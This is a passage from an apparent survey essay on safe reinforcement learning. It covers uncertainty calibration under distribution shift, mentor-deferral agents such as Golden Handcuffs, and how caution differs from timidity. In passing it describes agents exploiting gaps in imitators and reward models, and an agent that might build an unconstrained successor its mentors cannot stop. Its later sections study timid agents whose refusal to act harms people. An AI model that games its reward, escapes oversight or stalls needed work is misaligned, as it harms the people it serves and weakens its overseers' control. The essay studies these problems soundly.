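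Banerjee and Goan's measure of the link, κ, doesn't settle the matter. In theory, κ is how much the agent would learn about the dynamics from knowing the state, and vice versa. In practice, they add an ensemble's prediction error to a number computed from the sensors they hid and the delay they imposed. A robot in use wouldn't be told about such faults. A one-step delay contributes 0.3 by definition, nearly all of the 0.332 they report for the delay condition.

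Adding two uncertainties also doesn't measure whether they are linked. Two independent coin flips have one bit of uncertainty each, for a total of two. If the second coin always matches the first, the separate uncertainties still add up to two bits, although learning one result now reveals the other.

Banerjee and Goan did not test the remedy. The ensemble in their experiment is frozen and can't learn from a diagnostic movement, so they suggest adding a second one that can. Their argument that an agent sometimes has to act to find out what is wrong is still sound for faults like the loose wheel, if the agent has a test that is safe under every explanation it is considering. Shifting its weight may meet that condition on level ground but not beside a stairwell.

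### Calibration, diverse ensembles and wider training data

Some researchers think these weaknesses can be repaired. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline learning, assumes that ensemble disagreement is low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, and that only its scale needs correcting. It corrects the scale by conformal calibration, which sets error margins from the errors on held-out data. *UNIQ* cites Ovadia and colleagues for the claim that ensembles behave well under shift. Their results favor ensembles over other methods, but also show that calibration on ordinary held-out images can fail once the images change.

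Singh tried a similar correction on the ANYmal D model, with a separate factor for each prediction length. Singh fitted the correction on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth, where it brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the target of 68%. Large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with a target of 95%. For models tested on episodes they had not trained on, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks. The usual guarantee for conformal calibration assumes that new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, as if drawn from the same pool. A distribution shift can break this assumption.

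Cao and Bansal instead update the margin while the robot is working. Their filter works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the next internal state.
2. When the next camera image arrives, the filter infers the actual internal state and measures how far off the prediction was.
3. It sets a margin from recent errors, widening it after large errors and allowing it to shrink after small ones.
4. It looks for the least safe state within that margin of its next prediction, and hands control to the fallback policy if that state is too dangerous.

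The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In a test with recorded movements of a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, the world model received outdated images. The filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters.

This approach needs the shift to cause a visible error before it causes harm, which the slippery zone did but a hidden stairwell wouldn't. The filter also limits how wide its margin can get, and the guarantee for that limit is loose and again assumes exchangeability. With the settings for the simulated arm and a 100-step episode, the guarantee allows the error to exceed the margin on up to 47% of steps, and even this bound holds for only 95% of episodes.

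More diverse ensembles help to some extent. Singh replaced the models that share a network with fully separate ones, which brought the spread 1.8 times closer to the error at 100 steps and raised the share of errors within one standard deviation by six points. Letting each model in the released ensemble continue from its own predictions raised that share from 4.6% to 33%, still far below 68%. Diversity helps only if the models' differences affect their predictions in the new situation; separate models trained only on dry roads can still make similar predictions for a wet one.

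More varied training data has the clearest effect on goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the goal's position over a large area before the agent stopped relying on that position.

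How designers choose the training levels matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ordinary random variation with methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The search methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy they were designed to find. They can only search levels that the designer's generator can produce, so someone still has to think of moving the coin, or at least build a generator that can move it.

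The agent in *CoinRun* did not need to anticipate the shift. It kept learning in levels where the coins had been moved, without receiving any rewards there, and learned to go back for coins that a standard agent left behind. But it could learn this only by exploring the new levels after the shift.

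## Handing control to a trusted mentor in novel situations

An agent can safely explore after a shift if the worst result is a missed coin, but not if one of the new actions is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell from experience which is which. It can't guarantee a good outcome alone, but it could ask a mentor who knows which action is better.

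### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that agents meeting a common standard of good learning, asymptotic optimality, cannot avoid the danger. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected return eventually approaches the best it can still achieve from its current situation. The standard is modest, since an agent that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as any agent could there.

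Suppose the agent has driven off a ledge 50 times, survived, and never does it again. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st drop. An agent that stops at 50 would never get that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after 51 drops and after every later one, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep driving off the ledge. If each drop has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 drops and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it loses the ability to reach anything that could destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

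The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to collect nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. A Bayesian agent that weighs the risk may also stop exploring, but it may then miss a better strategy.

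Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from a stretch of the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designers must trust it not to cause the harm they are worried about.

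### Planning for the worst plausible world

When Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward, so it may carry out an untested plan that looks good on average. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent pessimistic. The agent assigns a probability to each of a huge collection of world models. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, the agent defers to the mentor. It may also defer when it expects the mentor to do much better.

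The safety proof uses an altered copy of the true model in which every reward is 0 once some event E has happened. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the true model has a probability of 0.9 and the altered one 0.01. With β = 0.995, the probabilities of the models that the agent ignores add up to less than 0.005, so the altered model can't be among them. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor. By moving β closer to 1, the designer can make it as unlikely as desired that the agent is ever the first to cause E.

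Cohen and Hutter's collection of models always includes one in which the new event is a disaster, and nobody has to list the disasters in advance. The members of an ensemble, by contrast, can all make the same mistake.

The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. Even a very pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the method is intractable for any rich collection of models, and the proof doesn't show how quickly the agent matches its mentor's performance.

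### Why staying close to an imitation isn't enough

Another approach, which might seem easier, is to penalize the agent for departing from human behavior. This is a common way to restrain language models during reinforcement learning. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give, on average, that they came from the agent and not from the policy it is supposed to resemble. In practice, that policy is a model trained to imitate people.

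Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting an agent's divergence from an imitator of people can permit actions the people would never take. Suppose people would never press a certain button, but the imitator has no data on them in a situation like this one, so it gives pressing the button a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of about 10 bits from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. A limit of 10 bits over the agent's lifetime would therefore allow it to press the button.

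Their main theorem is that, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while diverging only a limited amount from an ideal Bayesian imitator. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the reward, not on how safely the people being imitated behaved. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extraordinarily slowly.

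Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a system based on the language model Mixtral. The predictor did not readily rule out simple behaviors, and the agent exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do, but they had no tractable version to test.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where the designer chooses L to be a large number. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward as usual. Once it is used to rewards between 0 and 1, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying a new plan, like an employee who is too well paid to risk changing jobs.

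At each step:

1. The agent calculates the value of its best plan, which is a weighted average of future rewards and so lies between −L and 1.
2. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
3. Whatever the value, there is also a small and shrinking probability that a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the first action of its best plan.

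Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to a lasting disaster, in which every reward from now on is −L. Without a disaster, the value can't exceed 1, so the value of the plan is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, the threshold is 2%, so a mentor takes over even if the agent is 98% confident that nothing terrible will happen.

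The agent's prior covers every program that could generate its observations and rewards, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Long experience of good rewards rules out the programs that predicted a reward of −L by now, but not a program in which the world carries on as before until E happens and every reward is −L from then on. That program is longer than the true one by roughly the length of a description of E, so if E is simple, the agent still assigns it a noticeable probability.

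The safety theorem makes this precise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. For example, a program can easily recognize the first time a robot drives onto a square that its moisture sensor marks as wet. Recognizing the first time it blocks a corridor that a patient urgently needs would take a much longer program. Even a complicated disaster is covered if it coincides with something simple that has never happened before.

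Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required. If C were zero, a 10-bit event would need an L of 1,024, and a 30-bit event would need more than a billion. The protection also ends once E has happened enough times. If L is 100 times the minimum, the agent can't cause any of the first nine occurrences of E, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent causing later ones.

### The price of a larger L

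Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the value falls to −1 or lower is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the prior gives to the true environment. This limit covers the agent's whole life, however long that is, but it grows in proportion to L. The table assumes γ = 0.99, a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, and C = 0, which is optimistic.

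| L | Probability of disaster that brings in a mentor | Longest event description covered | Limit on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 3 bits | 62,000 |
| 99 | 2% | 6 bits | 690,000 |
| 999 | 0.2% | 9 bits | 6.9 million |
| 9,999 | 0.02% | 13 bits | 69 million |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might defer far less often. But the proof gives no reason to expect that a designer could guard against many complicated events without having the agent defer to its mentors constantly.

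According to the performance theorem, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Leaving out constants, T^(2/3) is 1% of a million steps and 0.1% of a billion, so the agent eventually matches or beats every mentor almost all the time.

The constants are very large, though. The full bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed T anyway because each shortfall is at most 1. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 99, that term alone is larger than T until the agent has taken about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, or nearly seven million years at one step per second. The proof also uses long learning stretches, which with γ = 0.99 leave the mentors in control for about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion. A practical version would need a less cautious schedule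 and a new proof of the guarantee.

### What the handcuffs don't hold

The agent isn't computable, because no program can work out a prior over all programs. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, since there is some evidence that large networks also favor simple explanations. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a language model's reward model to be pessimistic and then trained policies against it. Those policies did better without a KL penalty than with one, while an ordinary reward model gave much worse results when the penalty was removed. This is evidence that pessimism can stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward, but the experiment involved no mentor and gives no guarantee about new events.

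The agent is also only as safe as its mentors. A mentor needs to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one, which is an advantage over schemes where a supervisor has to veto mistakes. Finding a safe action may be hard when the mentor takes over in a situation the agent has created. For example, a surgeon who takes over after an incision they would never have made may not know how to finish the operation safely.

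This agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. It won't be the first to reach an easily described achievement that is beyond all of its mentors, even a harmless one. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, provided somebody can verify that they are safe.

Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who later takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules out the first step towards building one only if that step is simple to describe and no mentor has taken it before.

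### Guarantees based on distance

Another line of work replaces the prior over programs with a measure of distance between situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many small sections and makes the safe action in each one independent of the others. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate over a long life.

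The problem becomes solvable under two main conditions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor's advice also has to carry over to similar situations, so that following advice from a nearby state adds a risk at most proportional to the distance. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray usually need the same treatment. The agent takes the action its learned policy selects unless the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor recommended that action, in which case it asks the mentor. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits the harm each one can do.

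The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions. Over T steps, both the number of questions to the mentor and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of values that describe a state. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one value per state asks the mentor on about 3% of its first million steps, and an agent with 12, as in Gehring and Precup's helicopter task, asks on about 59%.

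The safety guarantee improves just as slowly. The total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), because an agent that will run for longer uses a stricter distance rule from the start. With 12 numbers (n = 12), that factor falls to a tenth only when T reaches 10²⁶. Plaut and colleagues say that starting with recorded data could help a lot, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

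| | What counts as new | Safety guarantee | Reward compared with the mentor | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | An event that has never happened | The agent probably never causes it first | At least as good in the long run, at an unknown rate | Intractable |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A moment that a short program can pick out | The agent's policy never causes it first if L is large enough | Noticeably worse on about T^(2/3) steps | Not computable |
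| Plaut and colleagues | A state far from relevant earlier questions | Total extra risk tends to zero | Total loss grows more slowly than T | Needs exact distances, and slow when n is large |

Trained agents are less likely to meet the requirement for exact distances than any of the other conditions. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

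### When trained agents ask

Trinh and colleagues found that help consistently improved an agent's performance in CoinRun, even though many of its requests came too late. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots learned to detect and avoid states they couldn't get out of alone, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to ask for help if they entered one. They needed fewer interventions than robots trained with earlier methods. Asking at that point works when someone can reverse the mistake, such as by putting a dropped block back on the table, but it would be too late after a helicopter crash.

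Danesh and colleagues' benchmark showed that no method of asking for help was reliably best, and they also investigated why. Each agent had mastered its training tasks and gained access to an expert only after the tasks changed, so the designer had to set the threshold for asking without seeing the expert or the new tasks. The agent's score was its reward minus a penalty for every step on which the expert acted.

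The researchers worked around this problem by choosing thresholds in a rehearsal on the training tasks, where a deliberately undertrained agent took the learner's place and the fully trained agent served as its expert. The resulting thresholds were quite good, since choosing them by their actual performance on the new tasks hardly improved most results.

The alarms were the weak point. In 10 of the 19 environments, results improved substantially when a neural network, rather than a threshold on a single score, decided who should act. In 15 environments, such networks did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This fits the coin example, where the coin was visible in the image but missing from the agent's features.

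However, these networks had trained with the expert in the changed environments. A designer could do the same only if the agent can keep learning after the change and its early mistakes about when to ask are tolerable. The experts were also programs that were always available for a fixed penalty, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a human would cope with taking over in the middle of a task.

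## The difference between caution and timidity

Every request for help takes up a mentor's time, and the agent may have to stand idle until the mentor answers. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents damage. Giving up return or speed is cautious if it lowers the probability or severity of harm, and timid if it doesn't.

### Plotting harm against return

A designer can distinguish caution from timidity by training agents with a range of penalty weights and measuring each agent's return and harm separately. Increasing the penalty usually lowers the return. If harm also falls, the agent is becoming more cautious. If harm stays the same, the agent is becoming timid, and if harm rises, the penalty is causing damage.

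Suppose the delivery robot can also stand still, and the top row of its floor now has a harmless random bonus that averages zero and gives the detour a variance of 0.02.

| Penalty weight ψ | Best policy | Expected return | Variance | Error-state risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Shortcut | 0.81 | 0.0729 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 to 36 | Detour | 0.729 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Above 36 | Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

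Switching from the shortcut to the detour is caution, because it lowers the robot's expected return by 0.081 but keeps the robot out of the stairwell. Switching from the detour to standing still is timidity, because it lowers expected return by another 0.729 and removes only a harmless bonus. Both switches lower return and variance, so they look alike on a plot of variance against return. Replacing the stairwell with a rubber mat would make even the switch to the detour timid, but the plot wouldn't change.

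Many of the experiments on variance and TD errors recorded only scores and their spread, so the Q*bert agent that lost 98% of its score could look like the safest one. The test gives clearer answers where researchers counted failures. The drone that Kahn and colleagues made equally cautious everywhere was timid at all but the highest setting. Seo and colleagues' block-pulling arm is harder to judge. When it treated randomness as uncertainty, it lost nine successes for every failure it avoided, which might be acceptable in surgery but seems like a lot for pulling blocks from a stack.

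The designer should also run the test in situations the agent hasn't trained on. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) focuses on whether an agent acts cautiously in an unfamiliar situation after training, before it has had a chance to adapt.

### Worst-case learning beside a cliff

In 2003, Gaskett tested the worst-case version of Q-learning from Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* in a stochastic cliff world, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and its moves don't always go as intended. The agent never reached the goal, and García and Fernández report that Gaskett found the algorithm's extreme pessimism could be "more injurious than beneficial".

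Pessimism can backfire here. Suppose every move along the edge has a 1% chance of a fall, and a fall gives a reward of −100. The worst outcome is then −100 whether the agent walks along the edge or steps off on purpose, so an agent that compares only worst cases has no reason to prefer a 1% risk to a certain fall. If each step also gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, stepping off immediately even looks slightly better, because the worst case of walking is to take several steps and then fall anyway.

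Gaskett proposed a compromise with a parameter β between 0 and 1. The agent updates its estimate towards

r + γ[(1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available in the next state. β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. If the best action beside the cliff is worth 10 and the worst is a step over the edge worth −100, the state is worth 10 with β = 0, −1 with β = 0.1 and −45 with β = 0.5. The agent marks the state down for something it could do but never would. This makes sense if a faulty motor might take the wrong action, but otherwise the agent is avoiding a danger that doesn't exist. In Gaskett's experiments, an agent with β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as Heger's, though it did sometimes reach the goal.

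García and Fernández object more generally to methods that build caution into the value estimates, because the agent then no longer estimates the true long-run value of its actions. A designer who wants to know how much the caution reduces the return has to estimate the ordinary return separately.

### An investor that hardly invests

In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) trained agents to manage a simulated portfolio. A safe asset paid fixed interest, and the agents could sell it at any time. A risky asset had an interest rate that switched between high and low, locked up the money for a set number of steps, and sometimes defaulted. At each step, an agent decided whether to put a fixed fraction of its money into the risky asset.

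The agent that maximized average return took risks and earned the most, while an agent with a limit on the variance of its return earned less. A third agent maximized the Sharpe ratio (expected return divided by the return's standard deviation), a measure mutual funds commonly report, and almost never bought the risky asset. Tamar and colleagues suggest that other risk measures might be more prudent.

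They don't settle on a cause, but it is probably the formula. Suppose the safe asset earns 1 and the risky one earns 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An investor who puts a fraction x into the risky asset has a mean of 1 + 2x and a standard deviation of 2x. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1.5 when x is 1, 6 when x is 0.1, and 51 when x is 0.01, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero. Tamar and colleagues had to give every policy a small minimum chance of investing, since their method requires some variance. Investors usually subtract the safe return before dividing, which gives 2x / 2x = 1 for every x above zero and removes the incentive to avoid the risky asset.

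Whether the third agent was cautious or timid depends on what harm a default causes. If a default only loses money, the average return already includes that loss, and the agent was timid because it gave up more money than the defaults would have cost it. If a default would leave somebody unable to pay for an operation, avoiding the default could be worth the lost interest.

### Learning only from failures

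The Sharpe-ratio agent was timid because of its objective. An agent can also become timid because of how it learns, even when its objective would reward a better policy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this for CVaR with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the zone.

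If the short path takes 8 steps and the long one 20 (numbers chosen for illustration), the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Average return | CVaR, worst 5% | Chance of paying the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 1.6 | −68 | 20% |
| Long path | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Wander without reaching the goal or the guard | −32 | −32 | 0 |

Taking the long path is cautious because it gives up 5.6 points on average but avoids every penalty. Wandering loses another 28 points without preventing anything. CVaR ranks the long path first, so an agent that properly optimized CVaR would be cautious.

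The standard method for improving CVaR learns only from the worst 5% of episodes in each batch. During training, its agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In most training steps, the worst episodes all had a return of −32, because the agent wandered until it had lost that many points. The method weights each bad episode by how far its return falls below the cutoff for the worst 5%. When all the bad returns are −32, the cutoff is −32 too, so every weight is zero and the agent stops learning.

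More data doesn't help the agent get unstuck. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and the agent learns only from the worst 5% of episodes in each batch of 400, its chance of getting unstuck within a million training steps is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound further.

Their remedy, CeSoR, starts training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the agent learns from its successes early on. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions are hardest and generates more of them, in this case more guards and higher payments. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short path, because guards were too rare to deter it. With only the sampler, it still didn't learn from its successes. With both, it learned the long path.

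Two further tests put cautious and timid agents side by side:

- **Driving:** A car had to follow an erratic leader closely without hitting it. The leader braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The ordinary agent had rare accidents, and the standard CVaR agent stayed too far back. CeSoR kept a moderate distance and had no accidents, and its average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower. The standard CVaR agent did worse than the ordinary one even on CVaR.
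- **Servers:** An agent rented servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surged. The standard CVaR agent rented eight servers at all times. CeSoR rented five and added more during surges. The ordinary agent rented four by default, and its users waited longer during surges.

CeSoR requires the designer to control the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and harder on a road. It also learns about danger only from the return, so it wouldn't help with the overflowing tank.

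### The freezing robot

Robots in crowds can become timid without any training. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

Growing uncertainty is the obvious explanation. Suppose a robot half a meter wide meets one pedestrian of the same width in the middle of a three-meter corridor, with 1.25 meters free on each side. The robot isn't sure where the pedestrian will go, so it adds a margin on each side of the pedestrian that grows by 0.3 meters for every second it looks ahead. Beyond 2.5 seconds, neither side has room for the robot, so any plan that passes the pedestrian later than that looks unsafe.

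Better predictions would solve this example, but Trautman and Krause argue that predictive uncertainty has "little to do" with the problem. Suppose instead that three people walk abreast down the corridor, evenly spaced, and the robot can predict exactly where they would walk if it weren't there. The gaps between them are 37.5 centimeters wide, too narrow for the robot, so it is still stuck even with perfect predictions. It doesn't account for people making room for someone coming the other way.

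The proposed fix is therefore to predict the robot and the people together. In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates human cooperation, and they developed such a model, called interacting Gaussian processes. In a conference paper with the same main title, they extended the model to cover several possible goals per person and used 488 runs through dense crowds to make the case for cooperation. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* instead uses reinforcement learning, with a policy that accounts for the coordination between robot and people. The policy did better than earlier approaches in simulation and in real surroundings.

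A robot that relies on people to step aside takes a new risk, since a child or somebody looking at a phone may not move. Its designers should therefore count near misses as well as arrivals. But a wider safety margin doesn't always make a robot more cautious, as the freezing robot shows. The widest margins stop it altogether, and people can trip over a stationary robot in a crowd.

### The dark room

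An agent that aims only to avoid surprise may do best to stop acting. This problem comes from a debate about predictive processing theories of the mind, which hold that the brain's core aim is to minimize errors in its predictions about what it experiences. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) ask why a creature with this aim wouldn't sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens.

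Hunger doesn't explain why a creature that cared only about prediction errors would leave a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who lay with his eyes shut and predicted everything that would happen: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Another answer is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that creatures have built-in expectations, such as staying hydrated, and that most would find confinement in a dark room highly surprising. Lundh (2026) defends this view in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* and points out that cave-dwelling animals prefer something like a dark room, since their expectations differ from ours.

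Sun and Firestone worry that this answer explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, the same reasoning can explain dancing, giving to charity or anything else. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. It is also unclear why a thirsty person should drink instead of giving up the prediction that they will. Some predictions might be impossible to revise, but people who fast or go on hunger strike seem to revise even these. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that predictions carry different weights, which come from biology, habit or other people, and that no fixed ranking determines which one takes precedence.

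A third answer comes from *Curious Inferences*, where Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn about the world now to have few surprises in the long run. In their mathematics, the quantity that the agent minimizes over future actions includes a term that rewards gaining information, so the agent leaves the room even though this brings more surprises at first. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

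For someone designing an agent, what each answer requires matters more than which one is right about the brain. The agent that hid in an empty room in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiment behaved as the problem predicts. Built-in expectations would make it leave, but someone has to choose them. An expectation such as "I expect the patient to be alive" works as a goal, whatever the theory calls it. Choosing such expectations therefore means deciding what counts as harm, which the uncertainty-based definitions were meant to avoid. Curiosity requires less input from the designer, but an agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty has no particular reason to help people, for example by feeding them.

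### When waiting does the damage

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a drug that a patient needs within ten minutes, and the corridor is crowded. If the robot sets out, it has a 95% chance of arriving in time. Its reward is 1 if it arrives in time and 0 otherwise.

| | Expected return | Variance | Chance of bumping into someone | Chance that the patient goes without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
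| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Set out | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 1% | 5% |

Waiting has a known outcome, no variance and, once the robot has learned its value, no TD errors. It is therefore the safest choice by all three uncertainty-based definitions, even though it is certain to harm the patient. A mean-variance agent waits if ψ is above 20. CVaR computed over only the worst 5% of cases doesn't help either, because the return in those cases is 0 whether or not the robot sets out.

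Penalizing late deliveries makes this worse if ψ stays the same, because the penalty widens the range of returns. With a reward of −10 for a late delivery, the robot waits whenever ψ exceeds 1.8.

The caution test goes wrong in this example if the designer counts only collisions as harm. Waiting then appears to lower harm from 1% to zero, so the test classifies it as caution. Harm has to include damage from the agent's failure to act, which is easy to forget because accident reports don't cover robots that stay put. Instructing the agent to stop when unsure has the same weakness, as does having it defer to a mentor who can't come within ten minutes.

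### Looking before crossing

Sometimes the cautious action has the less predictable result. Suppose a robot is about to cross a road, and a car is coming one time in ten. If it crosses with its camera off, it has a 10% chance of being hit. If it turns the camera on first, it loses a second but can let any car pass.

An agent that avoids surprising observations has a reason not to look. If a robot standing on the pavement turns on its camera to check the road, the image will show either an empty road or a car, and the robot can't tell which in advance. Its average surprise from looking, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability of what it sees, is 0.47 bits. If it stays on the pavement with its camera off, its surprise is zero.

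Crossing blind also carries an average surprise of 0.47 bits, because the robot still finds out whether a car is coming, by being hit or not. So neither a penalty on surprise nor a reward for information distinguishes looking from crossing blind. Looking is better because the robot learns about the car while it can still avoid it. To recognize this, the robot has to know that being hit is bad and compare what it could do after each observation. If it does, looking easily passes the caution test, because it takes one second and reduces the chance of being hit from 10% to the chance that a car is coming and the camera misses it.

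### Paying too much for safety on purpose

Even so, excess caution has a reasonable defense. Designers rarely know the exact probability or severity of harm, so they will set the penalty too high or too low. If they set it too high, they lose some return but can lower it later, whereas setting it too low may allow permanent damage that raising it afterward can't undo.

García and Fernández describe Ryabko and Hutter's idea of a recoverable environment, in which the best policy is still achievable after any finite sequence of wrong actions. A maze without traps is recoverable, but helicopter flight is not, because a crashed helicopter can't take off again by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel turned a similar idea into a constraint. The agent may use only policies that let it return to its starting state with a probability the designer chooses. This makes the agent cautious about irreversible steps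 but leaves it free to make mistakes it can undo.

When mistakes are permanent, caution can raise the total return. Suppose a bold robot earns a reward of 1 a day and has a 0.1% chance each day of destroying itself, while a careful one earns 0.9 a day and has a 0.01% chance. The bold robot lasts 1,000 days on average and earns about 1,000 in total. The careful robot lasts 10,000 days on average and earns about 9,000. Over a single week, neither would probably have an accident, and the bold robot would look better.

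The defense also depends on delay doing little harm. A robot bringing clean sheets can wait half an hour for an empty corridor without leaving anyone worse off. If the same robot waits half an hour with the urgent drug, the patient goes without it for that time. A single penalty weight can't be right for both trips, because neither the variance of the return nor the robot's uncertainty about the corridor depends on what it is carrying.

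Caution during training has a less obvious drawback: an agent that explores too little, like Gehring and Precup's most cautious helicopter, can miss the best policy. In a simulator, where crashes do no damage, designers can let an agent explore boldly and save the extra caution for the real machine. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs are meant for agents that can't practice in a simulator first, and such an agent may make an enormous number of requests to a mentor.

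## Measuring harm directly and using uncertainty as a second signal

To tell caution from timidity, a designer has to measure harm separately from return, and can also use that measurement during training. In a constrained decision process, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, and maximizes expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. A cap on error-state risk is the special case where entering an error state has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

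### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Most methods turn the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The agent maximizes

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

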